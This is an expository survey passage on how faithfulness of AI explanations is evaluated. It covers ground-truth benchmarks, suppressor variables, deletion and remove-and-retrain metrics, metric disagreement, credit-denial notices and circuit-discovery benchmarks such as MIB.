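SHAP does little better than random scores in one column and worse in the other, although a logistic regression is about the easiest model to explain. This happens because OpenXAI treats the model's coefficients as the true explanation. The gradient of a logistic regression is its coefficients multiplied by a single positive number, so the gradient method automatically gets a perfect score. SHAP instead measures how an applicant's values moved the prediction away from the average. Suppose the coefficients are 2 and 1, and an applicant is average on the first input and 3 above average on the second. In log odds, SHAP assigns the inputs 2 × 0 = 0 and 1 × 3 = 3. This correctly explains why the applicant's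 score is unusual, but OpenXAI counts the ranking as wrong because the first input has the larger coefficient.

Integrated Gradients, as defined earlier, also multiplies by the distance from a reference input. Its perfect score suggests that OpenXAI used a version without that multiplication.

*Rule of Thumb* (2026) objects that this test rewards methods for giving every applicant the same explanation. The objection is fair if the purpose is to explain individual decisions, but coefficients are still the right standard for finding which one-unit change would move an applicant's score most. The test measures how well a method recovers slopes, and a poor result on it is not evidence that the method is unfaithful in general.

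### An input that the model needs but that says nothing about the outcome

The choice of ground truth matters even more when a model relies on an input unrelated to what it predicts. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model can predict the disease better by using age to correct the blood pressure reading. Age is then a suppressor variable.

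The simplest version has a signal s and a disturbance d, which are independent of each other:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

y = s

If s and d are each equally likely to be 1 or −1, there are four equally common cases:

| y = s | d | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

Knowing only x₂ doesn't help predict y, because y is 1 half the time whatever x₂ is. Knowing only x₁ gives the right answer 75% of the time, because x₁ = 0 occurs with both outcomes. The model x₁ − x₂ is always right, and it gives x₂ a coefficient of −1. In the second row, SHAP assigns 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, so all the credit goes to an input unrelated to the outcome.

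Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out how common methods behave on a version with Gaussian noise. Gradients, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all assign the suppressor nonzero importance. Looking only at the top-ranked inputs does not fix this, because the suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative input. The methods that give it zero use the statistics of the data as well as the model. One of them, Pattern, scores each input by its covariance with the model's output, which in the example above is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

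### Truth about the model and truth about the data

An input is important to the model if changing it can change the output. It is informative about the outcome if knowing it, without the other inputs, helps to predict the outcome. The two properties can come apart in both directions:

| Input | Important to the model | Informative about the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ in the example above | Yes | Yes |
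| x₂ in the example above | Yes | No |
| An unused card balance that is correlated with missed payments | No | Yes |
| Either input when y = x₁ × x₂ and both are randomly 1 or −1 | Yes | No |

Haufe and colleagues want explanations to credit only inputs that are informative about the outcome. They argue that people already interpret attributions this way and that the usual purposes of explanation depend on it. A radiologist may reject a good model after seeing that it relies on tissue unrelated to cancer. A scientist may mistake a suppressor for a new risk factor. A hospital that intervenes on a suppressor may change the prediction without helping the patient. They give the same warning about simple models such as linear regression.

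Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, by contrast, hold that an explanation should describe how the model produces its prediction, even if the model relies on a spurious correlation. Agarwal and colleagues agree. A ground truth based on the data is the same for every model trained on that data, so it cannot show that one model uses x₂ and another does not. That difference matters if the device that measures x₂ breaks.

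The last row of the table, where y = x₁ × x₂, poses a further difficulty for Haufe and colleagues. Neither input alone gives any information about the outcome, but together they determine it. A rule against crediting uninformative inputs would therefore deny credit to both. *cc-Shapley* (2026) makes this point with a similar example, and Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their definition considers one input at a time and that non-linear cases need further work.

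Haufe and colleagues accept that different users need different explanations. For example, a developer who wants to delete unused inputs needs a list of everything the model uses, including suppressors. Their example of a hiring model that puts weight on sex shows why facts about both the model and the data are useful. An auditor first has to find out that the model uses sex, and then needs the data to tell whether it does so to predict performance or to remove the influence of sex from another input.

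A method that claims to explain a network should be judged against the truth about the model, and one that claims to find real-world associations against the truth about the data. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) presents a method of the second kind, which extends Pattern to non-linear models. It reduced the credit given to suppressors on XAI-TRIS, a set of one linear and three non-linear image problems. A method that succeeds there by ignoring a suppressor would lose points on OpenXAI, where the correct answer includes the suppressor's coefficient.

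It is unclear how often suppressors distort explanations in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that various methods failed to reject suppressors in simulated data, but noted that the effect in real applications is hard to estimate.

### When the network does not use the rule

These tests can give the wrong result even when everyone agrees that the goal is to explain the model, because a network can predict the outcomes accurately without using the rule that produced them. Agarwal and colleagues, drawing on work by Faber and colleagues, describe a dataset in which the outcome depends on inputs A and B, while C and D are correlated with them. If the network learns to use C and D, an explanation that identifies C and D is correct, but the test counts it as wrong.

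The lender with two nearly identical figures for card balance has this problem, because high accuracy on test data cannot show which one the network uses.

Some benchmarks do not check whether the model has learned the rule. Moustafa's *A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods* scores explanations against the inputs in the rule on 11 synthetic datasets. The total score gives more weight to datasets graded as more complex, apparently those on which a standard model predicts worst and is therefore least likely to have learned the rule. *AGOP-IxG* scores explanations only for examples that the network classified correctly. This is only a partial check, because a network can reach the right class by using the wrong inputs.

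### Closing the gap between the rule and the network

One remedy is to design data on which only the intended rule works. Agarwal and colleagues generate well-separated groups of examples in which all inputs are independent and each group has its own list of relevant inputs. They prove that any accurate model must then follow the rule. However, making the inputs independent leaves out proxies and suppressors, which cause many of the hardest disagreements between methods. The proof also does not apply to networks that are only moderately accurate.

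Miró-Nicolau and colleagues instead measure the answer on the trained network. In their tabular test, inputs vary in steps of 0.01, and an input's true importance is the change in the output when that input falls by one step. This also works for inaccurate networks, because the reference no longer depends on the rule. But it again fixes in advance which question an explanation should answer. If the model stops counting missed payments at two, removing one of the applicant's four changes nothing. The true importance would be 0, and the credit of 2 from Integrated Gradients would count as an error.

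Evaluators can also plant a shortcut, an easy clue that the network will probably learn, and confirm that its predictions change when the clue does. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) placed shapes and dinosaurs on textured backgrounds. When each object appeared equally often on every background, three attribution methods assigned about 95% of the importance to the object. When some objects appeared mostly on certain backgrounds, that figure fell to 50–53%. The methods had detected that the network was now using the background. The correct percentage is unknown, so the test can show that an explanation moved in the right direction but not that it was accurate. A later section covers more elaborate planted behaviours.

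The strictest remedy is to choose the network's parameters by hand so that it calculates the rule exactly. Lee, Wong and colleagues did this for several simple behaviours and also trained ordinary networks on the same data. The table shows two methods' average squared error, where 0 is perfect. The Shapley method estimates Shapley values by sampling.

| Behaviour | Integrated Gradients, hand-built | Integrated Gradients, trained | Shapley, hand-built | Shapley, trained |
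|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| One input changes the weight of another | 0.000 | 0.084 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| One input cancels another | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| Logical AND | 0.000 | 0.044 | 0.010 | 0.045 |

The error for Integrated Gradients rises from 0.000 in the hand-built networks to 0.084 in the trained ones. This rise may come from the method, the network or both, because a trained network, unlike a hand-built one, may have learned something other than what was intended.

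Hand-built networks also helped find a software fault. In one of these networks, some inputs add the same amount to the score of every class, so they cannot affect the prediction. A widely used implementation of the attribution method DeepLIFT had an error of 62.9 on this network, while the calculation that the method's inventors recommend had an error of 0.

However, hand-built networks may not behave like trained ones. When one input cancels another, Integrated Gradients does worse on the hand-built network than on the trained one. Lee, Wong and colleagues suspect that their design concentrates the cancellation in units whose gradient is zero, while a trained network spreads it over many units. Knowing the parameters also does not determine what attributions should measure. The expected attributions are calculated by replacing inputs with a reference value, usually zero, so a method that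 divides credit differently will show an error even if it works as designed.

### From simple rules to images and text

An image has no natural units of explanation like the columns of a table, so the designer of a test must choose them. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues build on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds made of parts such as beaks, wings and tails. Removing a part reveals the background behind it, and the network has already seen birds with missing parts in training. But every pixel of a part receives the same true importance, so if a network recognises a wing only by its edge, an explanation that highlights just the edge will lose points.

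Changing the type of network can also make the result ambiguous. In the tests with balanced backgrounds, Lee, Wong and colleagues replaced their first image classifier with a vision transformer, which compares patches from all over an image. The share of importance assigned to the object fell from about 95% to about 70%. This could mean that the attribution methods work less well on transformers, or that this transformer used the background.

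For text, they trained a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a certain word appeared in the prompt. They then measured roughly how much of the importance each method gave to that word, with 1 as a perfect score. One version of the model responded more reliably than the other:

| Method | Less reliable model | More reliable model |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one piece of text at a time | 0.078 | 1.000 |
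| Shapley values by sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP, a faster estimate of Shapley values | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

The ranking is the same in both columns, but the scores depended more on the model than on the method. An evaluator who tested only the less reliable model might have concluded that every method failed.

Haufe and colleagues think such benchmarks are better at exposing failures than at validating methods, because no artificial dataset covers everything that happens in real data. Integrated Gradients, for example, made no measurable error on three of the four hand-built networks in the earlier table but came last on text. Lee, Wong and colleagues suggest that the method's straight path may not suit text, because there is nothing meaningful halfway between two words.

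## Testing explanations by changing or removing inputs

If an explanation marks an input as important, removing that input should change the model's output. An evaluator can check this on any network by rerunning the network on altered inputs, without knowing the rule behind the data. Most faithfulness metrics for feature attributions work this way.

### Four metrics

Let s(x) be the model's score for the output being explained, such as the probability of the predicted class. An explanation may give every input an importance score φ or only identify a set R of important inputs.

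The deletion metric removes inputs one after another, starting with the most important, and averages the score over L steps:

deletion = (1/L) Σₖ s(x without its top k inputs)

Deletion removes pixels from an image, starting with those the explanation ranks as most important, and plots the model's score at each step as the deletion curve. A good ranking makes the score fall early, so a lower curve is better. Insertion starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the most important pixels first, so a higher curve is better.

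DeYoung and colleagues introduced two metrics in 2020 for explanations that name a set of words:

sufficiency gap = s(x) − s(only R)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

A small sufficiency gap means that the named inputs nearly produce the score by themselves. High comprehensiveness means that the score collapses without them.

Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, treats the importance scores as predictions. The evaluator subtracts a random change I from the inputs and compares the fall in the score with the fall that the explanation predicts:

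infidelity = average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Here φ·I is calculated by multiplying each input's importance by its change and adding the results. A lower score is better, and the score depends on which changes the evaluator tries. In the earlier example of a model that stops counting missed payments at two and an applicant who has four, the gradient gives each missed payment an importance of 0, and Integrated Gradients gives each one 0.5.

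| Change | Actual fall | Squared error, gradient | Squared error, 0.5 per payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One missed payment fewer | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Four missed payments fewer | 2 | 4 | 0 |

An evaluator who tries only small changes will find the gradient more faithful, and one who removes the whole input will find the opposite.

### How two metrics can reverse a ranking

Suppose a model with three inputs gives these scores when some of them are missing:

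| Inputs present | 1, 2 and 3 | 1 only | 3 only | 1 and 2 | 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

One explanation names input 1 and another names input 3.

| Explanation | Sufficiency gap (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| "Input 1" | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 |
| "Input 3" | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |

Input 1 scores highest on sufficiency because it has the largest effect on its own, while input 3 scores highest on comprehensiveness because the other two inputs cannot replace it. Both calculations are exact, so better measurement would not remove the disagreement.

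Simple logical rules produce the most extreme disagreements between sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Suppose a model outputs 1 when either of two warning signs is present, and an applicant has both. An explanation containing only one sign has a sufficiency gap of 0, which is perfect, and a comprehensiveness of 0, which is the worst possible. If the model instead requires both signs, the same explanation has a perfect comprehensiveness of 1 and the worst possible sufficiency gap of 1.

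Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that infidelity can disagree with both of these metrics too. They construct a model with four inputs and a score from 0 to 20, in which adding an input never lowers the score. Each metric then picks a different winner among three explanations of the same output:

| Explanation | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency gap (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
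|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| B | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C | 28 | 14 | **19** |

### Altered inputs that the model has never seen

These examples take the model's score for an incomplete input as given. With a real network, part of the drop in score may come from the unfamiliar replacement rather than from the loss of the input.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured the size of this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They used ResNet-50, a standard image classifier that correctly labels 76.68% of test photographs from ImageNet. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed for the task, but the original network could not use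 it.

A steep deletion curve is weak evidence for an explanation, since removing random pixels also produces one. Removing fewer pixels reduces the problem. *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024) removes at most 15% of the image for this reason. The metric then tests only the highest-ranked pixels.

### When the reference input decides the winner

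The value that replaces a removed input also affects which method does best. If a model computes the score 2a + b for an applicant with a = 1 and b = 5, setting a to zero lowers the score by 2, and setting b to zero lowers it by 5. Methods that rank b first, such as Integrated Gradients with a reference input of zero, therefore do best on deletion. If the evaluator instead lowers each input by half a unit, the score falls by 1 for a and by 0.5 for b, so the gradient does best because it ranks a first.

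*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin et al., 2024) generalizes this argument to linear models. It proves that Integrated Gradients and several related methods achieve the best possible deletion score when the reference input is zero, and concludes that the gradient does when random noise is added to the inputs. The second proof is wrong because the noise is always positive. Adding it to an input with a positive weight raises the model's output, so the gradient's order gives the worst deletion score. The conclusion holds if the noise lowers the inputs, as in the example above. In either case, the best ranking depends on the reference input.

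The ranking of attribution methods by deletion also depends on the reference input in real networks. In a test of more than a dozen methods on a ResNet-50 with 11 reference inputs, including black, the average colour, random noise and shuffled pixels, the ranking changed greatly from one reference input to another. A researcher could therefore choose a reference input that favours a particular method.

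The ranking by insertion was much more stable on this network, but the stability came from a flaw in the metric. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of the reference input, which is far from anything in the training data. About 80% of the insertion score came from such unfamiliar images, so a method scores well mostly by quickly making the image look normal again.

Picard and colleagues argue that a reference input should remove information while keeping the image familiar to the network. None of the 11 reference inputs did both well. Some did not even work as empty inputs, because the network confidently assigned a class to an image containing only that input. Filling the removed region with realistic content from an image generator can also fail. If a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, the generator will replace the removed snow with more snow, and the score will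 not fall.

Their solution is to compute a separate reference image for each network, chosen so that the activations just before the last layer are close to zero. This image removed more information than the standard choices did at the same degree of unfamiliarity. However, the search may not find the best image, and low activations in one layer are only a proxy for the image containing no information.

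### Removing inputs and training again

Hooker and colleagues proposed a more expensive remedy called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a network and use an attribution method to rank the pixels of every image, in both the training set and the test set.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
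4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The further it falls, the better the method.

The new network was trained on altered images, so their unfamiliarity should no longer lower its accuracy. Hooker and colleagues first checked this on simulated data with 16 inputs, only four of them informative. They removed inputs in the worst possible order, leaving the informative ones until last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as it would if the informative inputs had been removed first, but with retraining it did not fall until 75% of the inputs were gone and only informative ones were left to remove.

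They then tested 18 versions of attribution methods on three collections of photographs, training five networks for every setting. Three common methods, Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, did worse than a random ranking of the pixels at every level of removal. SmoothGrad, which averages the explanations of 15 noisy copies of an image, did no better. But two variants of SmoothGrad far outperformed random rankings. One squares the scores before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, measures how much the scores vary between the copies.

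Squaring the scores alone raised the three basic methods from below the random ranking to slightly above it. A large negative score ranks high after squaring, but last in the original ranking. The poor result therefore depends partly on what counts as important, which the user of a heatmap may never have considered.

### What ROAR measures

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one the method explained, but argue that a fall in accuracy still makes it very likely that the original network used the removed pixels. Gevaert and colleagues disagree and leave ROAR out of their comparison. A retrained network can learn to use other parts of the image, so in their view the test measures how informative the pixels are in the data rather than how much the original model relied on them. The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class, as when a grey patch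 has the outline of a bird.

The lender with two nearly identical figures for card balance shows how a correct explanation can fail the test. Suppose the network uses only the lender's own figure, and an explanation correctly ranks it first. Once that figure is removed, a new network can learn to use the credit bureau's figure and predict just as well. ROAR would then score the explanation no higher than one that named a useless input. Hooker and colleagues point out that accuracy will drop once all the copies are gone, so they test several levels of removal, but a faithful explanation need not rank the unused copy second.

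ROAR also rewards the shape of a heatmap. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing part of an image at random. One removed scattered pixels and the other a single rectangle. Neither used any information about the model. This was the accuracy of the retrained networks on photographs of 200 bird species:

| Share of image removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
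|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 66% |
| 50% | 71% | 28% |
| 90% | 62% | 5% |

A network can often make up for a missing pixel from its neighbours, but not for a missing block. Blurring a heatmap joins its scattered pixels into blocks, and this lowered the retrained network's accuracy in 76 of 81 comparisons, though sometimes only slightly. Blurring uses no information from the network, so it can raise an explanation's ranking without making the explanation more faithful.

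An earlier experiment in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) supports the same conclusion. The paper's method scored slightly below two others with smoother heatmaps, and smoothing its heatmaps eliminated the difference.

This bias could also explain the success of squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread over the image. The two methods may have scored well because they identified what the network relied on, or because they removed solid regions. Comparing them with random heatmaps of the same smoothness would help distinguish these explanations.

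### Seventeen methods and twenty metrics

Because single metrics can be faulty in many ways, researchers have tried using many at once. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) presents LATEC, a benchmark that scores 17 attribution methods with 20 metrics, of which eleven measure faithfulness, six stability and three simplicity. The tests cover images, three-dimensional medical scans and point clouds, with three datasets and three types of network for each, for a total of 7,560 combinations.

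The table shows how some of the methods ranked on images, where 1 is the best and 17 the worst. ROAD is similar to ROAR, but it fills removed pixels with noisy estimates and does not retrain the network.

| Method | Deletion | Insertion | ROAD | Infidelity | Average of 11 faithfulness ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 3 | 2 | 9 | 12 | 4.8 |
| Expected Gradients | 4 | 1 | 7 | 11 | 5.9 |
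| Guided Backprop | 8 | 10 | 17 | 3 | 7.6 |
| ScoreCAM | 13 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 7.9 |
| LIME | 17 | 17 | 10 | 16 | 14.7 |

The metrics mostly agree that LIME does badly on images, but they agree on little else. For example, ScoreCAM scores well on infidelity but ranks near the bottom on deletion.

Metrics built on the same idea can rank a method differently. Deletion and pixel flipping both remove pixels in order of importance and track the output, but Integrated Gradients ranks first on deletion and tenth on pixel flipping. In LATEC's settings for ImageNet, one metric removes 50 pixels at a time and the other 224, and they may differ in other details.

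Klein and colleagues compared how much the faithfulness metrics disagreed with what would be expected by chance. For the two convolutional image networks, 14 methods were ranked on each metric. A method's ranks had an average standard deviation of about 3.3 places, compared with about 4 for ranks drawn at random. In a statistical test, the ranks varied significantly less than chance in 44% of cases on average, ranging from none for occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time, to all for Expected Gradients. The test has little power with only 11 ranks, so a nonsignificant result does not show that the metrics were no better than random.

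Metrics can agree with each other and still be flawed. The three simplicity metrics agreed in every case, but they gave compact heatmaps higher complexity scores than scattered ones. Klein and colleagues suspect this is because all three treat each pixel separately, without accounting for whether the highlighted pixels are adjacent.

Klein and colleagues rank the methods on each metric, average the ranks and report how much they vary. By this standard, Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that uses many reference inputs, is a good first choice. But the average depends on which metrics are included. Six of the 11 faithfulness metrics measure how the output changes as inputs are removed or restored, so methods suited to this procedure have an advantage. Klein and colleagues also say that LATEC only compares methods and does not establish how faithful any of them is.

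It is unclear how far such rankings generalize. Klein and colleagues found that rankings usually carried over between datasets of the same kind, but not from images to point clouds. Gevaert and colleagues found large differences between eight datasets of varying size and recommend rerunning the metrics for each new use. LATEC also did not reproduce one of ROAR's main results, since SmoothGrad and VarGrad brought no substantial gain in faithfulness.

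### Three choices inside every metric

Shanklin and colleagues offer a way to see why metrics disagree. They write each one in the same form, which they call a faithfulness functional:

faithfulness of explanation e = A over ω ∼ ν of ℓ(ω)

The three parts are choices that the designer of a metric has to make. The comparisons, ν, are the altered inputs on which the model runs. The assessment, ℓ, is a rule for how well the model's response to one comparison, ω, fits the explanation. The aggregation, A, combines the assessments into one number. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight metrics in this form, and each rewritten version ranks explanations exactly as the original does. Five of them are:

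| Metric | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Keep only the named inputs | The score should stay high | Mean |
| Comprehensiveness | Remove the named inputs | The score should fall | Mean |
| Prediction gap on important features | Add noise to the top-ranked inputs | The score should move, up or down | Mean |
| Infidelity | Make random changes | The score should change by the predicted amount | Mean |
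| Faithfulness correlation | Replace random groups of inputs | Record the fall in the score and the group's total importance | Correlation |

Deletion assesses explanations in the same way as comprehensiveness but averages over larger and larger sets of removed inputs. The prediction gap counts changes in the model's output in either direction, whereas comprehensiveness rewards only drops. For example, if a long credit history holds an applicant's risk score down, removing it raises the score. An explanation that names credit history then does well on the prediction gap but badly on comprehensiveness. ROAR differs from these measures because it changes the model as well as the inputs.

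On this account, two metrics give conflicting results because one tests whether the prediction depends on the highlighted words and the other tests whether those words are enough for the prediction. A list of highlighted words does not specify which claim is meant, so the evaluator has to decide based on how people will use the explanation.

### Notices of credit denial

Shanklin and colleagues apply this to a case where the law limits the choice. A US lender that rejects an application must tell the applicant the "principal reasons". According to the official interpretation of the rules, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, and the lender may not omit a principal reason. The lender need not explain how each factor counted against the applicant. The notices are meant to discourage discrimination and to help applicants correct errors or improve their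 chances.

Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for writing such notices when a complex model makes the decision. It groups related inputs into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It then uses Shapley values to divide the difference in log odds of default among the factors, and the notice lists those with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that this procedure is equivalent to choosing the notice that scores best on a version of faithfulness correlation. They then ask whether the law and its purposes support two of that metric's design choices.

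The reference profile is easier to choose. The notice explains why the lender denied the application instead of approving it, so the comparison should be with someone who barely qualified. One method suggested in the official interpretation uses the average of applicants at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a profile, but its published illustration uses a much stronger applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile of every input.

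The other choice is how to treat factors that act together. In an example from the paper, a short credit history and high use of available credit raise the log odds of default by 4, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently.

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in log odds if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
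| High use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list late payments and recent inquiries. If the figure for credit use is a reporting error, correcting it would help the applicant more than fixing either listed factor, but the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the last column would solve this case but would fail if the model added a penalty when either of two factors was bad, and both were. Fixing only one would then leave the score unchanged, so neither would appear in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the setting supports using a reference profile close to the passing score but does not determine how to treat combined effects.

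### Open choices or unreliable metrics

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover drew a harsher conclusion from the same disagreements, writing in 2025 that some of these metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Shanklin and colleagues reply that metrics differ mainly in what they are designed to measure, not in how accurately they measure it. They argue that because each rewritten metric reproduces its original exactly, the differences lie in the definitions.

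The three-input example supports Shanklin and colleagues, because the metrics disagree there without any measurement error. But reproducing a formula exactly cannot show that it measures what its designers intended. A faulty thermometer is still faulty even if we can write down the exact rule by which it turns temperature into a reading. Shanklin and colleagues accept that some choices, including the reference input, may be matters of measurement in some settings.

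The evidence from images suggests that many of these test details are irrelevant to the question being asked. Someone who asks why a network classified a photo as a husky doesn't need to know how it responds to grey squares, or whether pixels are removed 50 or 224 at a time. If such details change which method scores best, or if blurring a heatmap raises its score, the metric is unreliable for that question. In the credit case, however, the reference input is part of the question, because an applicant could reasonably ask whom they are being compared with.

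An evaluator can separate the two kinds of disagreement by first writing down the claim to be tested, for example "this applicant's score would fall most if this factor matched that of someone who just qualified". The evaluator can then vary any detail that the claim does not mention, such as the number of inputs removed per step. If the metric still ranks the methods in the same order, its disagreement with a metric for another claim is no reason to distrust it. If the order changes, the evaluator should not use the metric to choose between methods, even if its definition closely matches the claim.

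## Testing claims about features and circuits inside a network

To test a claim about a network's internals, evaluators change activations instead of inputs. Suppose a researcher claims that ten attention heads in a language model carry out a task. An evaluator can intervene in three ways:

- Ablate the ten heads and see how much of the ability disappears.
- Keep only the ten heads, ablate everything else and see how much of the ability remains.
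- Run the model on one prompt while giving the heads the activations they had on another, and see whether the output changes as the claim predicts.

### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Barez and colleagues turn the first two interventions into scores:

necessity = 1 − (performance without the component / performance of the whole model)

sufficiency = performance with only the component / performance of the whole model

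Suppose a model's accuracy on the questions is 0.80. It falls to 0.20 without the ten heads and to 0.60 with only those ten. Necessity is then 1 − 0.20/0.80 = 0.75, and sufficiency is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75.

Specificity is how much removing the component affects the target task, divided by the sum of its effects on the target task and a set of control tasks. If removal lowers accuracy by 0.60 on the target task and by 0.10 and 0.05 on two control tasks, specificity is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.10 + 0.05) = 0.80. Adding another control task can lower this score but never raise it, so scores based on different control tasks are not comparable.

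The scores also need a chance baseline. If every question has five options, guessing gives an accuracy of 0.20. Removing the ten heads reduces the model to that level, so it destroys the whole ability, although necessity is only 0.75. A useless component that leaves the model guessing would still get a sufficiency of 0.25.

The researcher's ten heads also need to be compared with random sets of the same size. Removing any ten heads gives later layers unfamiliar activations, which can damage the model whatever those heads do. If removing ten random heads lowers accuracy to 0.25, their necessity is 0.69, and a score of 0.75 for the researcher's ten is little reason to single them out. *MechRL* (2026) applies the same check to sufficiency by replacing a circuit with a random one of equal size, which should fail to reproduce the behaviour.

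Swapping activations tests a more definite prediction. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a claim that certain features store the carry in addition. The evaluator has the model add 17 and 25, which requires carrying a one, but sets those features to the values they had for 30 + 47, which needs no carry. If the claim is right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. Many kinds of damage would make the model answer wrongly, but few would produce exactly 32.

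### Components that cover for each other

A component can be mainly responsible for a behavior and still have a low necessity score if other components compensate when it is removed. The standard example comes from indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which a model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". In GPT-2 small, an early language model, a group of attention heads called name movers plays a primary role in this task. Wang and colleagues found in 2023 that ablating the name movers causes backup heads to become active.

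Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, measured how compensation by other components affects necessity scores. When they changed each group alone, the effect on the output was 0.14 for the primary heads and 0.74 for the backups. They then held varying selections of later components at their original values so that these could not compensate. The effects became 1.16 for the primary heads and 0.60 for the backups, which reversed the ranking. A low necessity score can therefore mean either that a component does nothing or that another one compensates for it, and the evaluator has to hold other components fixed to find out which.

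### MIB: comparing methods for finding circuits

MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares methods on IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions from a dataset called ARC. It uses four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. A method ranks the connections in a model. The evaluator keeps the top 0.1%, then the top 0.2% and so on, and gives the other connections activations from a matched prompt. Each circuit gets a score:

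faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

Here m is how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the answer for the matched prompt, and "empty" means that every component is ablated. A circuit that recovers nothing scores 0, and one with the same preference as the whole model scores 1. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) also reports circuits that score above 1, which prefer the right answer more strongly than the whole model does, and circuits that score below 0.

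Mueller and colleagues summarise faithfulness across circuit sizes with two metrics. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. For example, if faithfulness is 0.5, 1 and 1.5 at three equally weighted sizes, CPR is 1 and CMD is 0.33. If faithfulness is 1 at all three sizes, CPR is still 1 but CMD is 0. CPR is suited to finding components that help with a task, and CMD to explaining everything the model does on that task.

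The table shows CMD for some of the original methods:

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | ARC Challenge, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Exact effect of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | – |
| Gradient estimate (EAP-IG-inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Similarity of activations, without interventions (IFR) | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

The gradient estimate, which approximates each effect in several small steps, did best overall. Measuring the exact effects did much worse on Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is either because the method is slow and they used too few examples, or because the effects of changing single connections do not predict the effect of changing many together.

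The random scores show how CMD weights circuit sizes. If a method recovers nothing from circuits with up to half of the connections and then improves steadily to the full model, its CMD is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. Circuits with less than 10% of the connections account for only a tenth of the total, although small circuits are the ones people hope to understand. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore propose a summary that gives small circuits more weight.

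Later methods have improved on these results, but no method is best in every case. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight new methods from three teams. One team's method discarded connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the data, and reached a CMD of 0.01 on IOI with Qwen-2.5. But on multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1, its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for the older gradient estimate.

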